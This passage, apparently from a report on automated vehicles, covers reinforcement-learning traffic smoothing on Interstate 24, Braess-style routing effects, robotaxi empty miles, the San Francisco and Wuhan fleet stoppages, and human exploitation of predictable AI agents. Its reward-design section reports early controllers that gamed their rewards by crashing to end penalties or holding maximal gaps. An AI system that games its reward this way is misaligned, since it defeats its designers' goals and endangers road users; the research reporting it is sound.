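For Interstate 24, the team built a faster simulator with a single lane. The lead car replays a drive recorded on the real highway, including its braking and accelerating. A controlled car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. They drive according to the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameters that make waves grow. Lee and colleagues report that the westbound recordings, which the team mainly used for training, cover 8.8 hours and 772 kilometres.

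### Five versions of the reward

The team wanted the controlled car to save fuel for everyone, but a learning program maximises whatever reward it receives. Jang and colleagues list five versions of the controller. The first four chose the car's acceleration directly, and the fifth adjusted its cruise control.

| Version | What the reward counted | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own fuel and its acceleration | Crashes and very long gaps |
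| 2 | As in 1, plus a bonus for every time step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and long gaps; fuel economy usually got worse |
| 3 | As in 2, but with the fuel of the 24 following cars as well | No crashes; fuel economy up 20% overall and 27% for the controlled car, which kept the longest gap allowed |
| 4 | As in 3, plus a small penalty for long gaps | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% overall and 27% for the controlled car |
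| 5 | Fuel of the whole group, acceleration, deviation from a target speed, and gaps outside set limits | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% overall |

The first version penalized every step of driving, and a crash ended the penalties. With an invented penalty of half a point per step, for example, a full run of 1,000 steps scores −500, while a crash after ten steps scores −5. The second version added one point per step to reward staying on the road, but the crashes continued. Some policies in this version saved fuel for the controlled car but did not benefit traffic as a whole.

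The third version was the first in which the whole group saved fuel. Its reward counted the followers' fuel, but the team also gave the policy the leader's recent speeds and trained it to weigh rewards further in the future. The longer horizon probably mattered too. If each driver reacts about a second after the one ahead, the 24th follower responds to the controlled car's braking only after about 24 seconds, or 240 time steps. A policy optimized for only the next few seconds would miss most of the benefit.

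Long gaps remained a problem because they are an easy way to save fuel. Jang and colleagues note that the easiest way is to stop the car altogether. The early controllers therefore had a rule that forced the car to speed up once the gap exceeded 120 metres or 6 seconds, whichever was longer. The third version kept the gap as close to that limit as it could, and this continued until the fourth version penalised long gaps directly.

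The team used smoothed fuel formulas, in which steady driving uses the least fuel. A detailed model of one car's engine has jumps where the gears change, and a program that minimises fuel use in such a model may learn an uneven way of driving that suits only that gearbox.

The fifth version ran on the road. At each time step its reward was

1 − *c*₁*a*² − *c*₂(*v* − *v*\*)² − *c*₃*E* − *c*₄*G*

where *a* is the car's acceleration, *v* its speed and *v*\* the target speed. *E* is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the cars behind it, and *G* is 1 if the gap is outside the limits and 0 otherwise. The weights *c*₁ to *c*₄ set how much each term counts.

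### A fleet with a central planner

The team wanted software that could run on many ordinary cars. Most of the fleet were Nissan Rogues, where the controller couldn't read the distance or speed of the car ahead, only whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres. It also couldn't command the engine and brakes directly. Instead, a small computer imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel, and the Nissan's own system adjusted the speed. This made control less precise, but it kept the manufacturer's safety functions and let the team equip 97 cars instead of a handful.

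A central server partly compensated for the cars' limited sensing. Its program, the speed planner, estimated current traffic speeds from two sources. A commercial service supplied average speeds for sections about half a mile long, updated every minute but roughly three minutes late, and the test cars reported their own position and speed every second. The commercial data alone would put a traffic wave in the wrong place, because a wave that travels backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in three minutes. The planner smoothed the estimated speeds along the road so that cars approaching a jam would slow down early and gradually. It could also hold traffic back ahead of a bottleneck to spread the cars more evenly.

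Each car received its target speed over the mobile phone network. Below 60 miles an hour, the controller worked from these inputs:

- its own speed, and its speeds and accelerations over the last few time steps
- the planner's target speed where the car was, and 200, 500 and 1,000 metres further on
- whether there was a vehicle ahead
- the current cruise-control settings and its own recent requests

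It used these to choose a maximum speed and a following gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. After test drivers complained, the team limited the chosen speed to between 15 miles an hour below the car's recent average and 5 above it. The team added a separate network for speeds above 60 miles an hour because the low-speed network slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter in simulation.

It is unclear how much the planner contributed. In other simulations reported by Jang and colleagues, a controller with information about traffic further down the road saved an average of 16.6 per cent of energy over ten scenarios. A second controller, which learned to imitate the first using only what a car can sense nearby, saved 14.5 per cent.

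### Savings in simulation

Before the road test, the team simulated traffic in which the final controller drove 4 per cent of the cars. The table shows the change relative to traffic with only human drivers, using one of the two versions of the planner. The fuel percentages are calculated from the miles per gallon that Jang and colleagues report.

| Simulated scenario | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
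|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | −23% | +2.7% | −2.3% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Free-flowing traffic | About the same | +1.5% | +0.4% |

The 23 per cent is the fall in fuel used per mile, though Jang and colleagues call it a gain in fuel economy. Measured in miles per gallon, fuel economy rose by 30 per cent, from 37.9 to 49.2. This was a favourable case. With the other version of the planner, the saving in the same scenario was 17.5 per cent, and in another simulation based on a congested drive from Interstate 24, fuel economy rose by 9.1 per cent. The team also chose simulated human driving behaviour that would make waves grow, which leaves more for a controlled car to correct.

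### What happened on the road

The full test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, but weather and server problems disrupted it. On Monday, most of the fleet used ordinary cruise control while five cars ran the new controller. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars ran the controller on Wednesday, though the server was down for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all because its database searches took too long. The team fixed this by Friday, when all 100 cars took part.

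Even then, the controllers weren't always on. Lee and colleagues report that they were active 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. They attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication with the server. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the server trouble that Jang and colleagues record for Thursday. Controlled cars were also scarcer than in the simulations. Hayat and colleagues expected them to make up 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic.

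The waves didn't disappear, and Lee and colleagues hadn't expected them to with so few controlled cars. They describe a wave on Wednesday that weakened as it passed two active cars, grew again past four inactive ones, and weakened once more at the next active group. Later that morning, a stretch with high fuel use coincided with a time when every nearby controller was off. These examples suggest that active controllers helped, but the cause could run the other way. Hayat's test showed that stop-and-go traffic can itself switch a controller off, so inactive controllers may be a result of bad traffic as well as a cause of it.

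Jang and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in the camera data from Wednesday to Friday, between 7 and 9 a.m. They sorted vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. The farther back a vehicle was, the more its speed varied and the more fuel it burned.

However, the fuel figure is the fuel burned per unit of time. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second whether or not its driving is smoother. To show a saving, the researchers would need to compare fuel per kilometre in traffic with the same average speed.

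They also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered in slower traffic during one hour on Friday. The scatter was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind. This fits the idea that controlled cars calm the traffic just behind them, but the difference could also arise if drivers tended to have the controller on where traffic was already calmer.

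Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary and point out that nobody knows how the same traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day to use one morning as a baseline for another, and the only morning without the main fleet had bad weather. A future test could address this by switching the whole fleet on and off at random times during the same rush hour. So far, the 23 per cent saving has been shown only in simulation.

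### Does a ring predict a motorway?

The ring is a good model of a long road in one respect. With 21 cars on the ring, the wave reaches the controlled car once for every 20 human drivers it passes, as it would on a long road with one controlled car in 21. At the speeds in Arizona, this happened about every 20 seconds.

Other features of the ring make the controlled car's task easier. No one can change lanes or join from a ramp, so new waves arise only from the way people follow one another. After one lap, the controlled car has sampled the speed of the entire traffic stream, whereas on a motorway the conditions a kilometre ahead may be quite different. The number of cars on the ring is also fixed, so any rise in their average speed raises throughput. On a motorway, a bottleneck further on may limit the flow, and smoothing the traffic approaching it won't necessarily let more cars through.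 The 14 per cent gain in throughput is therefore the Arizona result least likely to carry over to motorways.

The controlled Toyota on Interstate 24 calmed traffic on an open road with several lanes, but only over a limited distance. If each lane holds 40 cars per kilometre (an assumed figure for dense traffic) and 4 per cent of them are controlled, there is a controlled car about every 625 metres in each lane, close to the distance over which the Toyota's effect lasted. At 2 per cent, the spacing is 1,250 metres, and drivers have time to form the wave again before the next controlled car. The 4 per cent share used in simulation may therefore be near the minimum for a continuous effect, although this estimate rests on one car and one wave.

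### Drivers who fill the gap

A gap that absorbs a wave also gives drivers in other lanes room to move in. In the example at the start of this section, the follower that completely removes the wave opens up an extra 150 metres. At 10 metres a second, a car with an ordinary following distance takes up about 22 metres, so nearly seven more cars could fit. Drivers already cut in ahead of robotaxis with less than 8 metres to spare, so they are unlikely to leave this gap empty.

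Each car that moves into the gap ahead of a controlled car takes up some of the room meant for absorbing the wave, so the controlled car must fall back again or brake with the traffic. Stern and colleagues warned that long gaps could encourage more drivers to change lanes into them, making the method less effective. They also noted that this is partly offset because each of those drivers leaves a gap in their old lane, which can damp waves there.

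Engineers can reduce the problem by having each controlled car smooth out less of the wave, which takes a shorter gap. The 30-metre gap that cuts a swing to 80 per cent of its size has room for only one extra car, but this approach works only if there are enough controlled cars to share the task. The fourth version of the reward penalised long gaps for the same reason. On the Nissans, the longest gap setting was 2 seconds, or about 20 metres at 10 metres a second, although the car could fall further back when the controller lowered its maximum speed.

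A car that cuts in front of a controlled car need not cause a new wave if the controlled car reacts gently. Lee and colleagues describe software for the Toyotas that first checks whether the new gap is safe, then gradually shifts from the old acceleration to the new one. In one recorded case, a car moved in 65 metres ahead and the main controller commanded sharp braking, but this software spread the change in acceleration over 2.9 seconds.

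### Who pays for smoothing?

The controlled car's passengers have a longer gap in front of them and more cars moving into it, while much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind. Their delay should be small. In the earlier example, a car that is on average 75 metres further back than it would otherwise be arrives 7.5 seconds later, however long the trip, and each cut-in adds a second or two. In the simulated wave, the average speed of all the traffic fell by 2.3 per cent, which adds about 20 seconds to a ten-mile journey, for other drivers as well as the controlled car's passengers.

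The controlled car seems to gain the most in fuel economy. Its fuel economy rose by 27 per cent in both the third and fourth versions, compared with 20 and 23 per cent respectively for the group. Its owner may therefore have a selfish reason to use the system. But in the second version, the controlled car saved fuel without helping anyone else, so a carmaker that designs only for its customers might not produce a controller that calms traffic.

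Even when the owner of a controlled car and the drivers behind it all save fuel, the owner gets only a small share of the savings. Suppose 25 cars would each burn 2 litres on a congested commute, and controlling the front car cuts each car's fuel use by 20 per cent. The owner saves 0.4 litres, and the 24 drivers behind save a total of 9.6 litres. If the owner would rather give up that 0.4 litres than put up with the long gaps, they will switch the system off, and the group will lose the full 10 litres of savings. The drivers behind can also benefit from the smoother traffic without leaving long gaps themselves.

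The test on Interstate 24 avoided this problem because the team recruited its drivers and told them to use the controller in their assigned lanes. Commuters would have no such instruction, but a road authority could pay them to use it, for example through lower tolls while the system is on. Carmakers could also make smoothing part of the default cruise control setting, which many people never change. The team fitted each Nissan with a small computer, a satellite-positioning receiver, a mobile hotspot and a circuit board that imitated button presses. A manufacturer whose cars already have positioning and a data connection could probably add the function through software, but it would still have to persuade customers to accept a car that hangs back while others pull in ahead.

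## Congestion from route choice and robotaxi fleets

Smoothing changes how cars move along a road, but congestion also depends on which road they take and how many cars are out. Automation can draw drivers to one road by making it faster than another, and it adds empty cars to traffic.

### How drivers settle on their routes

Suppose 4,000 cars travel from A to D every morning, some through B and the rest through C. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the route through B and last on the route through C. If 2,000 cars take each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by switching.

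Traffic engineers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. All the routes people use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is faster. It is the same idea as the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but with thousands of players.

Now suppose a shortcut from B to C joins the two narrow roads. If it takes 25 minutes, a driver who uses it spends 20 + 25 + 20 = 65 minutes, so no one gains by using it. If automation then cuts the shortcut's travel time to 5 minutes, the first driver to try it takes 45 minutes instead of 65, and others follow. Once all 4,000 cars use it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 85. Going back to an old route doesn't help, because it now also takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

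| Time on the shortcut | Cars using it | Every trip takes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 min | 0 | 65 min |
| 20 min | 1,000 | 70 min |
| 15 min | 2,000 | 75 min |
| 10 min | 3,000 | 80 min |
| 5 min | 4,000 | 85 min |
| 0 min | 4,000 | 80 min |

As the shortcut's travel time falls from 25 minutes to 5, each minute cut from it adds a minute to everyone's trip, an effect known as Braess's paradox. A driver who takes the shortcut uses both narrow roads and slows everyone else on them, but considers only their own travel time. Closing the 5-minute shortcut would save every driver 20 minutes.

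### When more automated vehicles mean more delay

Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, asked whether replacing human-driven cars with AVs could have the same effect. They used a standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads for the time a road takes:

time = *t*₀ [1 + 0.15 (traffic ÷ capacity)⁴]

where *t*₀ is the time on an empty road. They assumed that AVs follow closely and so take up less of a road's capacity than human-driven cars, and that every car, automated or not, takes its own fastest route.

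If all the traffic has the same start and destination, and AVs save the same proportion of space on every road, a higher AV share never increases total delay, because replacing human-driven cars with AVs has the same effect as removing some of the traffic. For example, if an AV takes half the room of a human-driven car, 600 human-driven cars and 400 AVs cause as much congestion as 800 human-driven cars.

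That guarantee fails if AVs save more space on some roads than on others. In one of Mehr and Horowitz's examples, AVs increase capacity only on a shortcut like the one above. Total delay rises 2.8 per cent, from 504.3 to 518.6, when the AV share goes from zero to 10 per cent. The road data printed with the example don't reproduce these totals. In the usual form of the puzzle, where congestion adds to the empty-road time, the same data give a smaller rise, from 544.8 to at most 547.0. In another example, AVs increase capacity on every road, but by different proportions, and total delay is higher when all vehicles are AVs than when none are.

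Delay can also rise if AVs arrive in one part of a city first. In a third example, some people travel from A to B, some from B to C, and some from A to C, either directly or through B. Only the travellers from A to B switch to AVs, and the road between A and B can carry four times as many AVs as ordinary cars. The table gives travel times calculated from the example's road data, again as the empty-road time plus the delay from congestion.

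| Trip | Units of traffic | Time without AVs | Time when A-to-B travellers use AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |

The AV passengers halve their travel time. The road they free up attracts more A-to-C drivers, who then continue from B to C and slow the 90 units of traffic already there. Total delay rises by 1.4 per cent. Mehr and Horowitz point out that the A-to-B travellers might live in a rich neighbourhood that gets AVs early, while people elsewhere face longer delays.

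They also prove that AVs can increase total delay by at most a third if they save the same proportion of space on every road and delay grows linearly with traffic. With the fourth-power formula above, total delay can at most slightly more than double. These are worst cases over all possible road networks, and the increases in the examples are much smaller.

### The cost of selfish routing

The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium, when all drivers choose their own fastest route, divided by the lowest total delay a planner could achieve. With the 5-minute shortcut, it is 85/65, or about 1.31. It cannot exceed 4/3 when there is one type of vehicle and the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

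Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, show that the ratio of total delay under selfish routing to total delay under a planner's best routes has no upper limit in mixed traffic. Suppose 100 human drivers and 1,000 AVs choose between two roads. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 0.6 minutes for each human-driven car on it, and AVs add no delay. If everyone chooses selfishly, all 1,100 cars end up on the second road and take 60 minutes each. A planner would send the human drivers down the first road, which also takes them 60 minutes, and the AVs down the second, which would then take zero minutes. Total delay would be one eleventh as large, and no one would be worse off. With only 10 human drivers, and a second road that takes 6 minutes for each of their cars, selfish routing causes 101 times as much delay as the planner's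 routes. Repeatedly dividing the number of human drivers by ten and multiplying the delay each one adds by ten makes the ratio grow without limit.

Real AVs take up room, so Lazar and colleagues calculate limits that depend on *k*, the largest ratio on any road between the space one type of vehicle needs and the space the other needs. They consider values from 1 to 4 realistic. The limits for straight-line delays are as follows.

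| Space ratio *k* | Selfish delay is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 times the best possible |
| 2 | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times |
| 4 | 5.33 times |

With the fourth-power formula and a ratio of 2, the limit is about 34, which is too high to be much use to a city. The model also treats each road separately, so a queue on one road can't block the next.

One of their examples, which is more relevant to planning, has two roads. On one, human-driven cars need more space than AVs, perhaps because AVs can follow closely on a motorway. On the other, AVs need more space, perhaps because they keep back on a street with pedestrians. Trips are much faster if each type uses the road that suits it, but the reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium. Once each type is on the wrong road, no single driver gains by moving, so someone has to get many of them to switch together.

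### A fleet that chooses routes together

A company with many robotaxis can account for how much its cars delay one another. If one company owns some of the cars in the Braess example with the 5-minute shortcut, it keeps them off the shortcut and divides them equally between the old routes, while everyone else uses the shortcut.

| Company's share of cars | Its passengers' trips | Other drivers' trips |
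|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 85 min |
| 10% | 83 min | 81 min |
| 25% | 80 min | 75 min |
| 50% | 75 min | 65 min |
| 100% | 65 min | – |

With these numbers, keeping its cars off the shortcut is the company's best plan even if it cares only about its own passengers' average time, though other drivers gain twice as much. At a share of 50 per cent, a passenger can see that the shortcut would be 10 minutes faster and may ask why the car isn't taking it. If the company gives in to every such request, everyone's trip takes 85 minutes again.

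A city could require AVs to follow a central plan. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) analyses such a plan for networks where the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic, and where human drivers choose the fastest routes for themselves given the routes the planner assigns to AVs. The upper limit on the price of anarchy falls as the AV share rises, and reaches 1 when every car is automated. But the planner has to know how many people want to travel and how traffic affects the delay on each road, and some passengers have to accept slower routes than they could have had.

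### Learning routes by trial and error

Cars that share a policy can keep traffic from reaching an equilibrium by all switching routes at once. Suppose 4,000 cars use the two old routes, without a shortcut. Human drivers are in 3,000 of them and divide equally between the routes. The other 1,000 are AVs, which all take whichever route was faster the day before. On Monday the AVs all go through B, which takes 70 minutes, while the route through C takes 60. On Tuesday they all go through C, which now takes 70. The AVs take 70 minutes every day, while human drivers average 65. If the AVs had divided equally between the routes, every car would have taken 65 minutes.

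In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) built a simulator to study how AVs that learn their routes by reinforcement learning affect the people around them, whose trips may get slower. The simulation starts with only human drivers, modelled as choosing routes that minimise their own travel time. The researchers then add AVs and test several strategies for them. The group has since released a simulation framework, *RouteRL* (2025), and a benchmark for comparing learning methods on city routing, *URB* (2025).

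The outcome depends heavily on the reward. If each AV's reward counts only its own travel time, AVs in the Braess example learn to take the shortcut like everyone else. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) argues that learning AVs must also account for their effect on others. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) makes the same argument for fleets that share roads with people.

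One way to build this in is a difference reward, which credits each car with the change its choice makes to everyone's total travel time. Suppose all 4,000 cars are on the shortcut and one returns to an old route. Its own trip takes 85 minutes, so a reward based only on its own travel time gives it no reason to move. But it now uses only one of the narrow roads, and the other 3,999 cars each save a hundredth of a minute on the one it left. A difference reward would include that saving, which totals about 40 minutes.

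Simulated commuters are much simpler than real ones, who may keep a familiar route for years or follow a navigation app. Learning time also matters more outside a simulator. If AVs need 300 days of trial and error to settle, a city would have unstable traffic for more than a year of working days, unless the company trained its cars in simulation first.

### Empty robotaxis and extra driving

Robotaxis also add traffic by driving without passengers. California requires companies to report this distance, which they measure themselves. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed the 86.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove there between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars had a passenger for 53.6 per cent of that distance and drove the rest on the way to a pick-up or while waiting for a request and repositioning.

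The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36 per cent in the first month to between 55 and 57 per cent by mid-2025, then stopped improving. The empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. Fleet growth helped at first, since a larger fleet usually has a car closer to the next customer, but it seems to have had little effect on the share lately. Hubbard's figure for the third quarter of 2026, with 47.9 per cent of miles empty, suggests the share with a passenger has fallen slightly.

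In Abdelhalim's data, a robotaxi drives an average of 1.87 miles for every mile it carries a passenger. If the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, the distance driven rises by 87 per cent, less any driving they would have done to look for parking. If they would have taken an Uber, the distance changes little, because ordinary ride-hailing cars are empty for more than 40 per cent of their miles, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites. If they would have walked or caught a bus, all 1.87 miles are extra. The mileage reports don't show which of these cases is most common.

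Waymo told Streetsblog (2026) that letting its cars park at the kerb between trips is important for reducing empty driving, and that it has a financial reason to reduce such driving because it owns the cars. But parked robotaxis take kerb space from other users, and a city like New York has little to spare.

Estimates of how automation will change the total distance driven come mainly from models, since no region has enough AVs to measure the effect. These estimates include extra trips that people would make because, for example, they could work on the way. One review of 195 estimates found an average increase of 5.95 per cent in distance driven. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road takes 23 minutes when the road is at capacity. With 5.95 per cent more traffic, it takes 23.8 minutes, so the delay grows by about a quarter.

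Other models predict less congestion because they assume that AVs increase capacity. Papers by Lazar and colleagues and by Mehr and Horowitz cite an estimate that capacity could triple if every vehicle were automated and connected. In the formula, only the ratio of traffic to capacity matters, so increasing capacity by 5.95 per cent would cancel the effect of the extra driving, and tripling it would remove nearly all the delay. But the automated cars that people can buy today reduce capacity because, as described earlier, they keep long headways in slow traffic. For some years, cities could therefore have more driving and less road capacity.

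### Why a whole fleet can stop at once

Human drivers hesitate, and their cars break down, for many unrelated reasons, so these problems seldom coincide. Robotaxis in a fleet share software, maps, a data link and a remote support team, and a fault in any of these can affect them all.

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening. If the causes are independent, an average of one car stalls per evening, and ten or more stall on about one evening in nine million. If all the cars share one cause, the average is the same, but all 1,000 stall on one evening in 1,000 and none stall on the others. Traffic can get around one stopped car, but a thousand can close a city's main roads. Both fleets have the same number of stoppages per mile, so that measure alone doesn't show the difference in risk.

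### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the street. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

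The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes the figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is more plausible, because Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationwide, and 1,500 different cars would have been half of them. Some cars probably stopped several times.

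People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA. Stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it had 70 remote operators, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough when requests arrive at different times. If, for illustration, each request took a minute to answer and 350 cars sent one at once, the last car would wait five minutes, and it might need help again at the next dark junction. The 1,600 stoppages average only 23 per operator over the whole event, so requests arriving together probably mattered more than their total number, although some of the 70 operators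 may have been off duty.

Before Waymo gave its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays grow. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't move even after an operator has answered it, so staff need to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if their software treats each car as a separate case. Smith adds that a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would have moved on, arguably belongs at Level 3 of the SAE scale rather than Level 4.

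During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service and had its cars pull over and park. It has since given them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation, and it says it has improved its staffing and how it prioritises problems. At the hearing in March, it would not say how many operators it had added or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, and it didn't commit to connecting its software to the fire department's notices of areas to avoid. A state law now requires robotaxi companies to let emergency crews get through to a person within 30 seconds.

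These changes mostly address dark traffic signals and slow responses, but the next large stoppage in the city had a different cause. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Human-driven cars were stuck in the same traffic, but robotaxis with similar routes and charging schedules are more likely to run low on power at the same time. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards on how AVs should operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

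### The Wuhan stoppage

In Wuhan, a fault within the robotaxi service itself caused cars to begin stopping in the middle of roads on the evening of 31 March 2026. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Traffic police said that at least 100 cars were affected and blamed a "system failure", according to Firstpost. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city in late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026), so most of the fleet may have kept running.

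The police reported no injuries, but *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. It attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers. Each car then stopped where it was, as it was programmed to do when it could not continue normally.

Stopping can be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous on an expressway, and a hundred stopped cars also block the tow trucks and staff who come to help. A car that can reach the hard shoulder or a side street without a data link avoids much of this. The commentary reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require such a capability, with the car's own system handling the situation when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

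Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). Regulators began granting permits again in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). At the start of August, Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan's Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang districts (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Most of the reopened area is on the outskirts, where traffic is lighter. By early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause or what it had changed (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether a similar fault could stop the fleet again.

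## How people take advantage of predictable automated agents

People exploit an automated agent when they gain at its expense by relying on a response it is sure to make. For example, anyone can stop a robotaxi that is working properly by stepping in front of it, whereas the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped because something had gone wrong. Following a robotaxi a little more closely or leaving it slightly less room is different from exploitation, because people may do so without noticing.

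### The crossing game

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, describes crossing a street as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. In this version, with invented numbers, a pedestrian who goes first gains 1, one who waits gets 0, and one whom the car hits loses 1,000. If the car yields with probability *p*, stepping out is worth on average

*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

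This is positive only if *p* is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

| Approaching car | Chance that it yields | Average value of stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 90% | −99.1 |
| Human driver who is already slowing down | 99.95% | +0.5 |
| Automated car that always yields | 100% | +1 |

Even if a driver yields nine times in ten, the remaining risk is enough to keep pedestrians on the kerb. Millard-Ball notes that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. They don't have that worry with an autonomous vehicle, so they can cross whenever it has room to brake. In a passage quoted in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), Millard-Ball wrote that, for passengers, the trip would be like driving past crowds of unsupervised five-year-olds.

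A company can't deter pedestrians from stepping in front of its automated cars by announcing that the cars will sometimes refuse to stop. Once a pedestrian is in the road, braking delays the car by only a few seconds and not braking may kill someone, so pedestrians know the car will brake whatever the company has said. Volvo and Google have also promised to accept liability for collisions, according to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's, which makes such a threat even harder to believe. Human drivers deter pedestrians without making threats, because their attention sometimes lapses involuntarily. To create the same doubt, an automated fleet would have to hit about one in every 1,000 people who stepped in front of its cars.

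A fine can deter people without injuring them. If the car always yields, pedestrians do better to wait only when the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than going first is worth to them. Suppose going first saves ten seconds, the pedestrian values this time at 5 cents, and one such crossing in 1,000 leads to a ticket. Any fine above $50 is then enough. Pedestrians can believe the threat of a fine because an authority, unlike a car that refuses to brake, loses very little by issuing a ticket.

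### Experiments with AI partners

The crossing game assumes that people will use an advantage once they are sure of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption in nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each participant played one game, once, with either an anonymous person or an AI. The AI cooperated about as often as people did in the same position.

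In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. If the choice passes to the second player, they can split the points evenly, 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A point was worth 2 cents, so betraying the first player earned an extra 60 cents. The table shows how often participants cooperated in each game.

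| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

Distrust doesn't explain these results, because 83 per cent of second players in the trust game expected the AI to cooperate, and 79 per cent expected a human to. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain them either. In the stag hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner ends up with more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating, and people treated the AI and the human about equally in that game. In the reciprocity game, participants could split $2 equally or keep it all after the other player had taken a risk with nothing to gain. Those who kept it all felt much less guilty if the other player was an AI.

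The evidence is strongest for the trust game. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken were significant in one-sided tests but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in two-sided ones. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, participants still exploited it in the trust game but cooperated more than before in chicken. The researchers suggest that people may have been more averse to risk during the pandemic. The laboratory evidence is therefore weakest for chicken, which is the game most relevant to traffic because it most resembles merging or crossing a street.

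An AI has no use for money, but a robotaxi often carries a passenger who loses time when people take advantage of it. In the repeated experiments, half the participants learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, and they still took advantage of it in the trust game. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* also tested cases where a person had delegated the decision to the AI. People facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five of the paper's games.

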